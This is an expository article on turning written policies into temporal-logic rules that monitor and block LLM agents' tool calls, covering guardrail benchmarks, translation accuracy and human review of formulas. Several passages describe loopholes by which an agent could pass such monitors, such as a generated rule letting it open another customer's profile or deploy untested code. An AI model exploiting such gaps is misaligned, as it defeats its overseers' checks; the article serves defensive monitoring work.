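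Such a reward would also need a measure of whether the agent helped the customer. An agent that never issues a refund complies perfectly with the approval rule, so training on that rule alone could teach it to do nothing.

### Blocking calls that depart from the reference

*AgentLTL* also tested its rules as a guardrail for seven larger models, without training them. In the "block-and-warn" setting, the system blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. The "soft-block" setting doesn't allow this override and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

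| Model | Compliance: no blocking / block-and-warn / soft-block | Correct answers (%): no blocking / block-and-warn / soft-block |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 0.717 / 0.623 | 32.5 / 30.0 / 27.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 0.961 / 0.877 | 50.8 / 91.1 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 0.829 / 0.799 | 43.3 / 40.3 / 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 0.867 / 0.530 | 55.6 / 78.6 / 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 0.896 / 0.937 | 98.9 / 84.2 / 91.1 |
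| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 0.823 / 0.739 | 94.4 / 71.1 / 64.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 0.891 / 0.724 | 82.8 / 76.7 / 59.7 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Accuracy fell for five of the seven, although the paper says that block-and-warn helped most models on accuracy too. The average accuracy gain of about two percentage points comes entirely from Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Soft-block lowered accuracy for all seven models.

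Blocking can make an agent less accurate. Without it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall sequence. Block-and-warn raised that pass rate to 66.4%, but correct answers fell to 71.1%. Some of the original violations were probably harmless. In the task with even and odd numbers, an agent could process all the even numbers first and get the same total, but its calls would not match the reference order.

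AGENT-C and ContrAgent blocked calls that a company's policy prohibited, and their agents mostly finished at least as many tasks as before. *AgentLTL*'s rules also prohibit departures from one solution. A strong model that finds another valid solution has to abandon it, and the interruptions may cause new mistakes.

These tools only do arithmetic, so ending a run early loses nothing except the answer. In a real workflow, stopping an agent after it has charged a customer but before it has placed the order could be worse than the violation.

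## Translating written instructions into formulas

*AgentLTL* derives its rules from a program that already performs the task correctly. A company usually has only written instructions, and one sentence can fit several formulas. Suppose a team tells its coding agent, "Don't deploy until the tests pass." At least three formulas match those words:

- The weak version, (¬deploy) W pass, forbids deployment until the tests have passed once.
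- The strong version, (¬deploy) U pass, adds that the tests must pass at some point in the session.
- The per-change version, G(change → ((¬deploy) W pass)), forbids deployment after each change to the code until the tests pass again.

| Log | Weak | Strong | Per-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *change*, *pass*, *deploy* | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| *change*, *pass*, *deploy*, *change*, *deploy* | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
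| *change* | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| *deploy* | violated | violated | satisfied |

An agent that tests once, deploys, edits the code and deploys again has released untested work. Only the per-change version forbids this. If the agent edits the code and stops, perhaps because the user only wanted a draft, the strong version is violated because the tests never passed. In the last row, the agent deploys code that somebody else changed before the session began. The log contains no *change*, so the per-change version allows the deployment without any test. The team probably wants the weak and per-change versions together, although its instruction doesn't mention changes or repeated tests.

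Even with both formulas, the agent can deploy untested code. It might start the tests, edit the code while they run, receive a pass for the old code, and deploy the new code. This log satisfies both formulas because a *pass* follows the last *change*. To catch the problem, the labelling function would have to check which version of the code the tests covered, much as AGENT-C matches a customer to an order.

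### From a sentence to a rule about tools

Most translation systems work in stages. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, distinguish three, which would treat the deployment instruction like this:

1. Lifting replaces the phrases that describe events with placeholders: "Don't prop_1 until prop_2."
2. Translation turns the result into a formula: (¬prop_1) W prop_2.
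3. Grounding ties each placeholder to something in the agent's environment, such as a call to the deployment tool and a test report with no failures.

Grounding also requires the team to decide whether a deployment to a staging server counts, and whether a report with skipped tests is a pass.

Three systems from 2023 established this approach. NL2TL used a large language model for lifting and a smaller, specially trained model for translation. Lang2LTL lifted and then grounded commands for robots. nl2spec left grounding to users and showed them which part of the formula came from which phrase, so they could correct one fragment without rewriting the rest.

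Sometimes the logs don't record what a formula's placeholder stands for. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules to logs from existing agent-security benchmarks. The logs mostly lacked approvals, timestamps and changes of state, so general temporal rules became simple checks for risky actions, and a list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

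*VIGIL* (2026), which enforces the written policies of add-on "skills" for agents, addresses this problem in its translation prompt. The model may use only names that appear in its inputs, and must answer "Unsupported" if it can't ground a rule. A program then rejects any clause that is badly formed or doesn't fit the known tools and arguments. This prevents the model from inventing propositions, but the unsupported rules still need another means of enforcement.

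### How researchers mark a translation

The crudest method compares the text of the model's formula with that of a reference formula, so it penalises harmless differences. For example, Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent paper writes a refund rule in its appendix as ((¬refund) U check) ∨ G ¬refund. This accepts the same traces as (¬refund) W check, but a text comparison would mark one wrong if the other were the reference.

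A test of semantic equivalence avoids this. A program such as Spot, a widely used LTL toolkit, searches for a trace that satisfies either the translation or the reference formula and violates the other. If no such trace exists, the translation is correct. There is no partial credit, so the strong version of the deployment rule is wrong if the reference is the weak version.

These equivalence tests usually assume infinite traces, which can mislead a company whose agents work in sessions that end. Consider two formulas for "never issue two refunds in a row":

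- G(refund → X ¬refund)
- G(refund → ¬X refund)

The formulas X ¬refund and ¬X refund are equivalent over infinite traces. But at the last step of a session that ends with a refund, X ¬refund is false because there is no next step, while ¬X refund is true. A model graded on equivalence over infinite traces could therefore get full marks for a formula that flags every session ending in a refund.

The third method runs the translated formula on sample traces. English and colleagues' benchmark, VLTL-Bench, has two traces for each sentence, one that should satisfy the rule and one that should violate it. Two traces can't distinguish every reading of a sentence. If the satisfying trace for the deployment rule were *change*, *pass*, *deploy* and the violating trace were *deploy* alone, the weak and strong versions of the rule would both classify the traces correctly.

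On VLTL-Bench, checking formulas against sample traces gave almost the same scores as checking semantic equivalence, but only because the benchmark used both satisfying and violating traces. On its search-and-rescue sentences, the best system's formulas correctly classified 75.0% of the traces that should satisfy the rule and 79.4% of those that should violate it. They classified both traces correctly for only 54.4% of sentences, whereas a benchmark with only satisfying traces would have reported 75.0%. These figures imply that every faulty formula classified exactly one of its two traces correctly. That would happen if a wrongly grounded proposition appeared in neither trace, since the formula would then often give both the same verdict.

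### Formulas with placeholders and formulas with real objects

VLTL-Bench contains thousands of sentences about a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights, built from 43 templates that each pair a sentence with a formula. English and colleagues tested each stage separately, giving it correct input from the stage before. They then combined the best components into a complete system. The table shows the best result in each row, as a percentage.

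| Stage | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting (overlap with the correct phrases) | 94.4 | 96.6 | 93.1 |
| Translation with correct placeholders | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grounding of single propositions | 82.3 | 69.5 | 34.4 |
| Grounding of all propositions in a sentence | 68.6 | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| Complete process | 54.4 | 60.1 | 46.2 |

Grounding was the weak stage. The warehouse has 80 kinds of object, and the sentences describe them indirectly, so a model has to map "long chair" to bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" to wine_glass.

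The last row needs some caution because a correct formula normally requires all of its propositions to be correct, yet the complete process scored higher than whole-sentence grounding for traffic lights and the warehouse. The language models used for grounding were also small and are now old, the newest being GPT-4.1-mini. Grounding would probably be easier for a coding agent with 20 clearly named tools than for the warehouse.

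The perfect translation scores came from T5, a small language model fine-tuned for the task. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) improved this kind of model with a system called GraFT. GraFT lets the model choose each symbol only from those the grammar allows next, at most 20, so the formula is always well formed. With 2,000 training examples, it translated between 99.1% and 99.9% of sentences correctly on three older datasets.

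Those datasets contain between 2,130 and 11,153 sentences but only 39, 142 and 188 distinct formulas, so most test sentences probably had a formula that the model had already seen in training. When GraFT was trained on two datasets and tested on the third, its accuracy was 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on which dataset was left out. In the same experiment, its accuracy on the datasets included in training was only 48.3% to 73.1%, so unfamiliar sentences can't explain the whole drop from 99%.

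### Harder formulas

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of formulas in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* by generating them at random. They removed contradictions, trivial formulas and duplicates, which left 897, then added rewritten versions of some of these to reach 1,475. A program turned each formula into stilted English, and three language models each paraphrased the result. The models under test had to recover the formula from a sentence that already contained the placeholders. They marked an answer correct if it was semantically equivalent to the original formula.

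They also tested the models on VLTL-Bench's requirements, which reduce to 42 distinct formulas. Each cell gives the percentage correct with no examples in the prompt, then with a few.

| Model | New benchmark | VLTL-Bench requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7 / 69.0 | 69.0 / 76.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8 / 66.8 | 73.8 / 73.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 / 59.4 | 71.4 / 73.8 |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3 / 53.5 | 61.9 / 66.7 |
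| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5 / 46.7 | 66.7 / 69.0 |

Translation success fell as formulas became more complex, and Bayat and colleagues used a regression to separate several kinds of complexity. The strongest predictor was the size of the smallest automaton they could build for the formula. An increase of one standard deviation in automaton size cut the odds of a correct translation by about 56%, with the other measures held constant. The same increase cut the odds by about 35% for the number of symbols in the formula and by about 23% for temporal depth (the number of temporal operators nested inside one another). The length of the English sentence mattered much less and was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

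Some of the apparent translation errors were caused by mistakes in the English paraphrases. The researchers inspected the paraphrases that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about 9 to 11 percentage points. Because they inspected only sentences on which every model had failed, their corrections could only raise the scores.

When Bayat and colleagues then replaced the placeholders with coloured regions that a robot had to visit or avoid, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell to 48.4%. Grounding probably accounts for much of the drop, but GPT-5.4-mini had also rewritten the sentences as natural instructions and may have changed the meaning of some. The steps after translation were far more reliable. The software found a controller for 97.3% of the correctly translated requirements it could handle, and each of those controllers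 satisfied its formula.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports the lowest scores. Its dataset has almost 219,000 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace, medical devices and financial transactions. Each requirement comes with definitions of its propositions, for example that p means "lane departure detected". The system first writes each requirement in restricted English, with words such as "always" and "until", then converts this to LTL with a program that can't change the meaning. The final training stage rewarded formulas that were well formed and neither contradictory nor trivially true.

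The system's output was well formed 93.7% of the time but equivalent to the reference only 27.8%. The general-purpose models in the comparison, all from 2024, scored between 12.9% and 15.4% with five examples in the prompt. Quansah and Bonnah report that these models often used propositions missing from the definitions.

The system automatically rejects formulas that are badly formed, contradictory or always true, but these checks caught only 28.4% of the wrong translations. The rest passed the checks but meant something different from the original instructions. All three versions of the deployment rule would also pass.

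Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the undetected errors by hand. In 41%, an operator covered the wrong part of the formula. Another 28% came from confusing related operators, most often "until" and "weak until", which also distinguish the strong and weak deployment rules. In 17%, propositions were wrong, missing or invented.

Errors of scope can be hard to see. Suppose a model moves one bracket in the per-change rule and writes G((change → ¬deploy) W pass). This forbids deployment only in the same step as a change. If each step contains one action, the agent can never break the rule. The automatic checks would still accept the formula, because they don't include the constraint that *change* and *deploy* can't occur together.

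### Requirements from real documents

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tests how models handle sentences that people actually write, which random formulas and templates don't show. The test used 15 requirements from seven software specifications. Six models translated each requirement five times, choosing their own propositions, which gave 450 formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa judged these by hand and accepted any reasonable interpretation.

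About three-quarters of the formulas were correct. GPT-5.2 did best, with 83%, and GPT-5 mini did worst, with 63%. Accuracy varied much more between requirements than between models. All the models translated two requirements correctly every time and three others 97% of the time, but they translated one correctly only 27% of the time and another only 17%.

The requirement with 17% allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. Models tended to formalise when the override had to be available but leave out the ban under those two conditions. The same mistake is easy to make with "Deployments are allowed except during a freeze." A formula like G(¬freeze → allowed) does not constrain steps during a freeze, so an agent could deploy then without violating it. The team needs G(freeze → ¬deploy) to rule that out.

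Under the requirement with 27%, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

Neither sentence is long. Newcomb and Ochoa had rated the override requirement as only medium difficulty, and rated one of the two requirements with perfect scores as hard. The requirement they rated hard described a failed connection and repeated attempts until one of several events occurred, so its phrases corresponded closely to "if" and "until". Permissions, exceptions and roles were harder for the models because they had to supply logic that the sentence only implied.

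Asking the models again didn't solve this. Four of the six failed on the override requirement in all five attempts, so a company that generated five formulas and took the most common one would often have got the same misreading. Agreement between attempts was also a poor guide to accuracy in general. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy but the lowest consistency, partly because it wrote the same rule in different ways.

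Models also often chose propositions poorly. They packed several events into one proposition, or defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as separate propositions when one proposition and its negation would do. If a labelling function then marked both as true at the same step, the formula would not detect the contradiction. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model a list of propositions in advance, though someone would have to write it.

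### Why the scores range from 28% to 100%

On VLTL-Bench, the small T5 model translated every sentence correctly, while Claude Opus 4.7, a far more capable general-purpose model, got at most 32 of the 42 formulas right. Different conventions probably explain part of the gap.

One VLTL-Bench sentence requires prop_3 to come directly after prop_2 when prop_2 comes directly after prop_1. The reference formula starts with "globally", so the rule applies throughout the trace, although the sentence contains no word for "always". An example in Bayat and colleagues' prompt follows the opposite convention. It translates "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" as prop_1 → G prop_2, which applies only if prop_1 holds at the first step. A model that copied this convention would lose marks on VLTL-Bench. Fine-tuning can teach a model a particular benchmark's conventions, but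 a general-purpose model has to guess them.

The intended meaning of a company policy is usually clear. "If the tests fail, tell the team" applies every time the tests fail. If a model leaves out the operator G ("always") when translating this rule, the formula covers only a failure at the first step.

Human graders can overlook this difference. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted all 30 translations of their first requirement, including GPT-5.2's formula (f ∨ ¬a) → X e. Read literally, this formula restricts only the start of a trace, so a strict equivalence test would have rejected it unless the requirement also concerned only the start. Newcomb and Ochoa's 75% and Quansah and Bonnah's 28% therefore reflect different grading standards as well as different sentences.

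Bayat and colleagues' random formulas have up to 80 symbols and nine levels of temporal operators, while the per-change deployment rule and the confirmation rule for refunds each have two levels. Scores on large random formulas therefore probably exaggerate how often a model would get such rules wrong. For short rules, the larger risks are choosing the wrong interpretation of the instruction and attaching the propositions to the wrong events.

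Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are the newest models in these tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones, which probably make fewer errors of scope and grounding. But a stronger model still can't tell from "Don't deploy until the tests pass" whether the team wants the tests rerun after every change. It could ask the team or check their other documents. Dantas and colleagues found no system in their survey that could turn ambiguous text into specifications proven correct and complete in open-ended settings.

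### How AGENT-C and ContrAgent get their rules

Systems for language agents can make grounding easier by telling the model which tools exist. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write AGENT-C rules from τ-bench's retail policy. The prompt contained the policy and a complete rule for cancelling an order, with an explanation. It also described the tools and listed the functions that query their state, so the model didn't have to invent any propositions.

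The generated rules then guarded Qwen3-8B on the ordinary retail tasks. Conformance was 100% and utility was 42.1%, the same as with the researchers' handwritten rules.

The paper prints one generated rule next to its hand-written counterpart, both for get_user_details, the tool that opens a customer's profile. The hand-written rule requires an earlier lookup to have returned the same user ID that the agent is about to open. The generated rule has a wildcard in place of that ID, so any successful lookup by email is enough. An agent could look up Sophia Hernandez and then open Ethan Thomas's profile without breaking the generated rule.

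The generated rule also contains six requirements, one for each tool that changes an order. Each requires the agent to open a customer's profile before using that tool. But the model joined the six with "or" instead of "and", so an agent satisfies this part of the rule if it obeys just one of them. It automatically obeys a requirement if it never calls that requirement's tool.

Kamath and colleagues describe both rules as correct and the extra checks as redundant, since other rules cover them. The matching scores don't show whether this is right, because they report results for the generated rules only on ordinary tasks, in which customers usually ask about their own accounts. A missing identity check would matter most on the adversarial tasks.

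ContrAgent gives the model less freedom. The language model writes a formula with placeholders, and a program then binds each placeholder to one of ContrAgent's deterministic tests. The system translates the formula back into English so that a person can review it, but this helps only if the reviewer notices where the translation differs from the original instruction. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used language models to help write the contracts, which people then inspected. They leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

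ContrAgent also checks whether an agent could satisfy all the contracts at once. If not, it reports the smallest sets of contracts that conflict. This check would catch a case where one rule requires a deletion that another forbids, but it would often miss a misread rule, because a misread rule often doesn't conflict with any other.

One of the paper's own examples contains a mismatch of this kind. The appendix lists the rule that sending a message requires fresh confirmation after the agent has read untrusted content. The accompanying formula is equivalent to (¬send) W reconfirm and doesn't mention reading. The log *reconfirm*, *read*, *send* satisfies the formula, although the agent never reconfirmed after reading the content. The formula also forbids an agent that has read nothing suspicious from sending a message without confirmation. A formula closer to the English is

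G(read → ((¬send) W reconfirm))

This has the same form as the per-change deployment rule, and the printed formula has the same form as the weak one.

Example traces could expose such mistakes before a rule goes into use. English and colleagues suggest giving them to translation systems, so that the systems can test their own formulas without a human check. The examples must include the cases where the likely readings disagree. When two formulas differ, an equivalence checker can automatically produce a trace that satisfies only one of them. For the weak and per-change deployment rules, it might return *change*, *pass*, *deploy*, *change*, *deploy*, and the team could say whether the agent should be allowed to do that.

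## Whether people can read the formulas

If a language model writes a team's rules, somebody needs to check them. ContrAgent, for instance, has a person review each formula. The review is useful only if the reviewer can tell which traces the formula allows, and experiments suggest that even specialists often can't.

### Common misreadings

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL in a research talk and the audience, some of whom knew LTL, missed it. In the first of four rounds of tests, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for one another, and the team kept those that produced the most revealing mistakes. Later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English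 into formulas, and decided whether a trace satisfied a formula.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, then tested LTLf on students at a UK university and attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace logics, and ordinary LTL on a US embedded-systems class. The first three rows of the table come from the 2022 study and the others from this later one.

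| Group | People | Wrong descriptions of formulas (%) | Wrong formulas written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students | 57 | 23 | 47 |
| Researchers who knew LTL | 29 | 15 | 28 |
| Logic students, thinking aloud | 11 | 24 | 47 |
| UK students, 2023 (LTLf) | 22 | 16 | 21 |
| UK students, 2024 (LTLf) | 18 | 16 | 25 |
| Symposium attendees (LTLf) | 24 | 20 | 34 |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48 | 66 |
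| The same class, after the lecture | 24 | 39 | 63 |

The questions differed between groups, so small differences between rows mean little. The symposium attendees were also short of time. Still, every group found writing formulas harder than reading them, which is mildly encouraging for a team whose model does the writing. But even people who work with these logics misdescribed 15% to 20% of the formulas, and the formulas were short.

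Most questions were about coloured lights. The next table shows the commonest errors with an agent's actions instead.

| Error | Formula | Trace that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out "always" when writing "every refund is eventually confirmed" | refund → F confirm | *lookup*, *refund* satisfies the formula, though nobody confirms the refund |
| Thinking that "until" lets the second event never happen | (¬refund) U approve | *lookup* violates the formula |
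| Thinking that "until" ends the first condition | hold U approve | {*hold*}, {*hold*, *approve*}, {*hold*} satisfies the formula, though the order stays on hold |
| Thinking that "eventually" picks out the first occurrence, when writing "exactly one refund" | F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund) | *refund*, *lookup*, *refund*, *lookup* satisfies the formula |
| Writing "and" for "and then" | approve ∧ refund | *approve*, *refund* violates the formula |
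| Thinking that "next" covers all the steps in between, when writing "never three refunds in a row" | G ¬X X X refund | *refund*, *refund*, *refund* satisfies the formula |

In the 2022 study, the most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always", among researchers as well as students. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud read "until" as its weak version. Experts also made the "exactly one" error. In the later study, 14 people made it, including some at the symposium.

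Everyday language probably causes some of this. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination." Most listeners would assume that the motor then stops, but the formula `on U destination` doesn't require that. Gordon reanalysed data from an LTL study in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* and linked errors to this kind of unstated meaning.

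People can also misread a formula by overlooking that traces are finite. Suppose an agent must check a queue at every other step once it has started, and we write this as G(check → X(¬check ∧ X check)). Each check requires another one two steps later, so the last check in any session breaks the rule, and the monitor would flag every session that contains a check. Seven answers in the LTLf tests missed this problem in a formula of the same form. One answer was only that the trace needed at least three steps.

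### Judging what a rule allows

Beyond paraphrasing a formula, a reviewer must decide whether every trace it allows is acceptable, including traces nobody has thought of. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that handles numerical quantities and time limits.

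Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a set of rules for the blue team's movements. They had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could obey the rules. Each person judged 30 cases. The rules appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

Mean accuracy was 45%. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did lean towards that answer, and were right more often than not when the rules were valid but usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A company reviewer with the same habit would picture a well-behaved agent, see that the rule permits what it does, and approve the rule.

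People more familiar with formal methods scored a little higher (the correlation was 0.28). But they were highly confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones, so a company couldn't use an expert's confidence to decide which rules to recheck.

The 45% figure doesn't apply directly to refund rules, because participants were new to the game and had to work out routes across a grid as well as read the logic. Still, the approval rule is simple mainly because it has one condition, and a full operating procedure has dozens.

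### Putting the formula back into words

ContrAgent shows its reviewer an English version of each formula. Newcomb and Ochoa had their models add a short explanation that matches parts of the requirement to parts of the formula, to help people who don't know LTL.

Siu and colleagues partly tested this remedy with a text format that replaced the symbols with English and put each condition on its own line. Participants preferred it, but they were not significantly more accurate with it than with raw formulas, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty. A freer paraphrase might help more than this close translation, but it would also give the translator more room for error.

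A paraphrase can hide an error in the formula, especially when the same model wrote both. Suppose a company asks for exactly one refund and the model produces F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund), which allows several. If the model has learned to associate this formula with "exactly one", it will probably translate it back as "the agent issues exactly one refund". The reviewer then sees a paraphrase that matches the instruction, even though the formula doesn't. If the model still has the instruction in its context, it can also repeat it without interpreting the formula.

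This risk is plausible but hasn't been measured. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) finds that language models handle LTL's syntax better than its meaning. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues) warns that models may share people's misconceptions about LTL, in which case asking a model to check the output doesn't help.

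A second model that never sees the instruction can't copy it, but may have learned the same mistakes as the first. A fixed program would translate the formula literally: "At some step there is a refund, and from the next step on there is none." That is accurate, but a hurried reader could still take it to mean only one refund. Even a perfect translator can't remove ambiguity in English itself. For example, "Don't deploy until the tests pass" is a fair translation of both the weak and the strong deployment rules.

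### Judging example traces

With example traces, the reviewer doesn't have to read any logic. The team only has to say whether an agent may issue a refund, look something up and then issue another refund.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK around this idea. It gets several candidate formulas from a language model, typically about four, and can add variants that contain known human misreadings. It then searches for traces that satisfy some candidates but not others, and shows them to the user in pairs to judge. PICK drops a formula after two of the user's judgments contradict it, and selects one only if the user has accepted at least one trace that satisfies it. PICK reports when no formula survives, which means that either the model never produced the right one or the user's judgments were inconsistent.

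In the LTL experiment, people with almost no knowledge of LTL did as well as participants with training. The wrong candidates were realistic because they came from people's answers in the misconception studies. The median user judged 8 traces when there were three candidates, 10 when there were seven and 13 when there were nine, a manageable amount of work for a rule that may govern thousands of sessions. Prasad and colleagues also report that PICK made users more accurate with access-control policies and regular expressions. The main LTL result compares novices with trained participants, so it is weaker evidence that the same person does better with traces than with formulas.

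People also make mistakes when judging traces. In early trials with regular expressions, PICK dropped a candidate expression after a single judgment against it, and many participants eliminated every candidate. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) replace labelled examples with multiple-choice questions about a program's behaviour because they consider labelling too error-prone.

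*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a system that lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size and eliminates those that conflict with the user's answers, so it doesn't need a language model to propose candidates. In one example, a user wants a robot to deliver each object before picking up another. The system's current candidate is G(pickup → F X deliver), and it shows the user the trace *pickup*, *pickup*, *deliver*. The formula allows this trace, so when the user rejects it, the system eliminates the formula. For refunds, the same kind of question would show whether one confirmation may cover two refunds.

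The system found the right formula for all 36 test rules when it compared every remaining candidate. On average it needed 6.2 answers beyond an initial ten, with up to 5.1 million formulas to choose from. But a program acted as the user and labelled every trace correctly. A single wrong label from a person would permanently eliminate the right formula. PICK's two-judgment threshold is meant to prevent this.

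Short examples also can't settle every question about a long task. "Eventually send the report" and "send the report within 100 steps" agree on every trace of up to 100 steps, so only a longer trace can distinguish them. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* uses the same kind of construction to distinguish "eventually" from versions with a fixed limit. A tool could summarise such a trace as "100 steps without a report, then a report", so people wouldn't have to read every step.

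Wrong labels are harder to spot. If the approval was for a different order from the one refunded, a display of propositions still shows only *approve* followed by *refund*, and the reviewer will accept it. Showing the tool calls and their arguments next to the propositions would reveal the mismatch.

### Checking the parts, and using templates

The translation system nl2spec lets users correct a formula one piece at a time. This should help with a misread phrase, but pieces that look right can still combine badly. One participant in the 2022 study tried to write "exactly one" in roughly this way:

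((¬refund) U refund) ∧ F(refund → X G ¬refund)

The first part requires a refund to occur. Any step without a refund satisfies the second part, although it seems to require that no other refund follow the first. Nothing ties the two parts to the same refund either, so the trace *refund*, *lookup*, *refund* satisfies the whole formula. Neither Greenman and colleagues nor Siu and colleagues tested piece-by-piece checking as a separate method. Researchers at Tel Aviv University are asking software engineers nine questions about LTL formulas to find out which aids make the formulas easier to understand.

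The evidence for templates is better. With a template, the writer picks a common pattern, such as "A must come before B" or "B must follow every A", and fills in the events. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) had 215 participants formalise compliance rules in LTL, in a language for processing streams of events, or with templates. Rules written with templates were more correct overall, although more advanced users did equally well with the event-processing language.

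This experiment tested writing rather than reading. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues studied reading in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, using a language whose patterns look like English sentences. People understood the commonly used patterns well, but the researchers caution that a pattern's intuitive meaning may not match its formal one.

The approval rule and the confirmation rule both fit standard templates, so a company could write them without a language model. The company would still have to choose the right template, and an example trace with two refunds after one approval would show a manager what the choice involves.

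## A privacy rule with exceptions and remedies

Templates work well for rules like "A must come before B". Laws and company policies also contain exceptions, though, and they often state what to do after somebody breaks a rule. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL might not suit norms of this kind. His example is a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

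1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. A body that collects it illegally has a defence if it destroys the information before looking at it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information without permission to collect personal information.

Suppose an agency with no court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information. But the agency never had permission to collect it, so Section 3 still prohibited collecting the medical information, and nothing in the act excuses doing so. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high-court judges and law professors, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

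A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises only when somebody breaks another duty. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, find one in Article 20 of the Act. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Governatori calls such a duty "compensatory" if performing it makes up for the breach, so that the outcome is still legal but less than ideal. He reads Section 2 of his act this way.

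### From the act to LTL

In deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, O p means "p is obligatory". O ¬p means "p is forbidden", and "p is permitted" usually means that p is not forbidden, or ¬O ¬p. G and F are related in the same way as obligation and permission, because F p is equivalent to ¬G ¬p. Governatori therefore used G for prohibitions and F for permissions.

The first difficulty was formalizing the remedy. "Personal collection is forbidden and happens anyway" becomes G ¬personal ∧ personal, which no trace can satisfy because G includes the present step. Governatori replaced this formula with a new operator for compensation. The operator can also be written in ordinary LTL, as in the first row below. Every formula below must hold at every step.

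| Intended meaning | Formula |
|---|---|
| Without an order, don't collect personal information, or else destroy it | ¬order → (G ¬personal ∨ F(personal ∧ F destroy)) |
| With an order, personal collection is permitted | order → F personal |
| If personal collection is forbidden, so is medical collection | G ¬personal → G ¬medical |
| If personal collection is permitted, so is medical collection | F personal → F medical |

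The agency's log is {*personal*, *medical*}, {*destroy*}. The destruction satisfies the first formula, and the second doesn't apply because there was no order. The third was supposed to forbid medical collection whenever personal collection is forbidden, but it applies only if the agency never collects personal information, so the agency avoids Section 3 by breaking Section 1. The log also satisfies the fourth formula, so the formalisation classifies it as compliant.

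### Describing the compliant traces directly

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation. "Forbidden" doesn't mean "never happens", and "permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". They skip the deontic words and describe three kinds of trace (the first formula is slightly shortened here):

- **Fully compliant:** G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
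- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)
- **Violating:** F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

Every trace satisfies exactly one of these. The agency's log is violating because it contains a step with *medical* and no *order*. Running both formalisations on a few more logs shows how badly the first translation fails:

| Log | Governatori's four formulas | Alechina and colleagues' classification |
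|---|---|---|
| {*personal*, *medical*}, {*destroy*} | satisfied | violating |
| {*personal*}, {*destroy*} | violated | weakly compliant |
| {*personal*} | violated | violating |
| {*order*} | violated | fully compliant |

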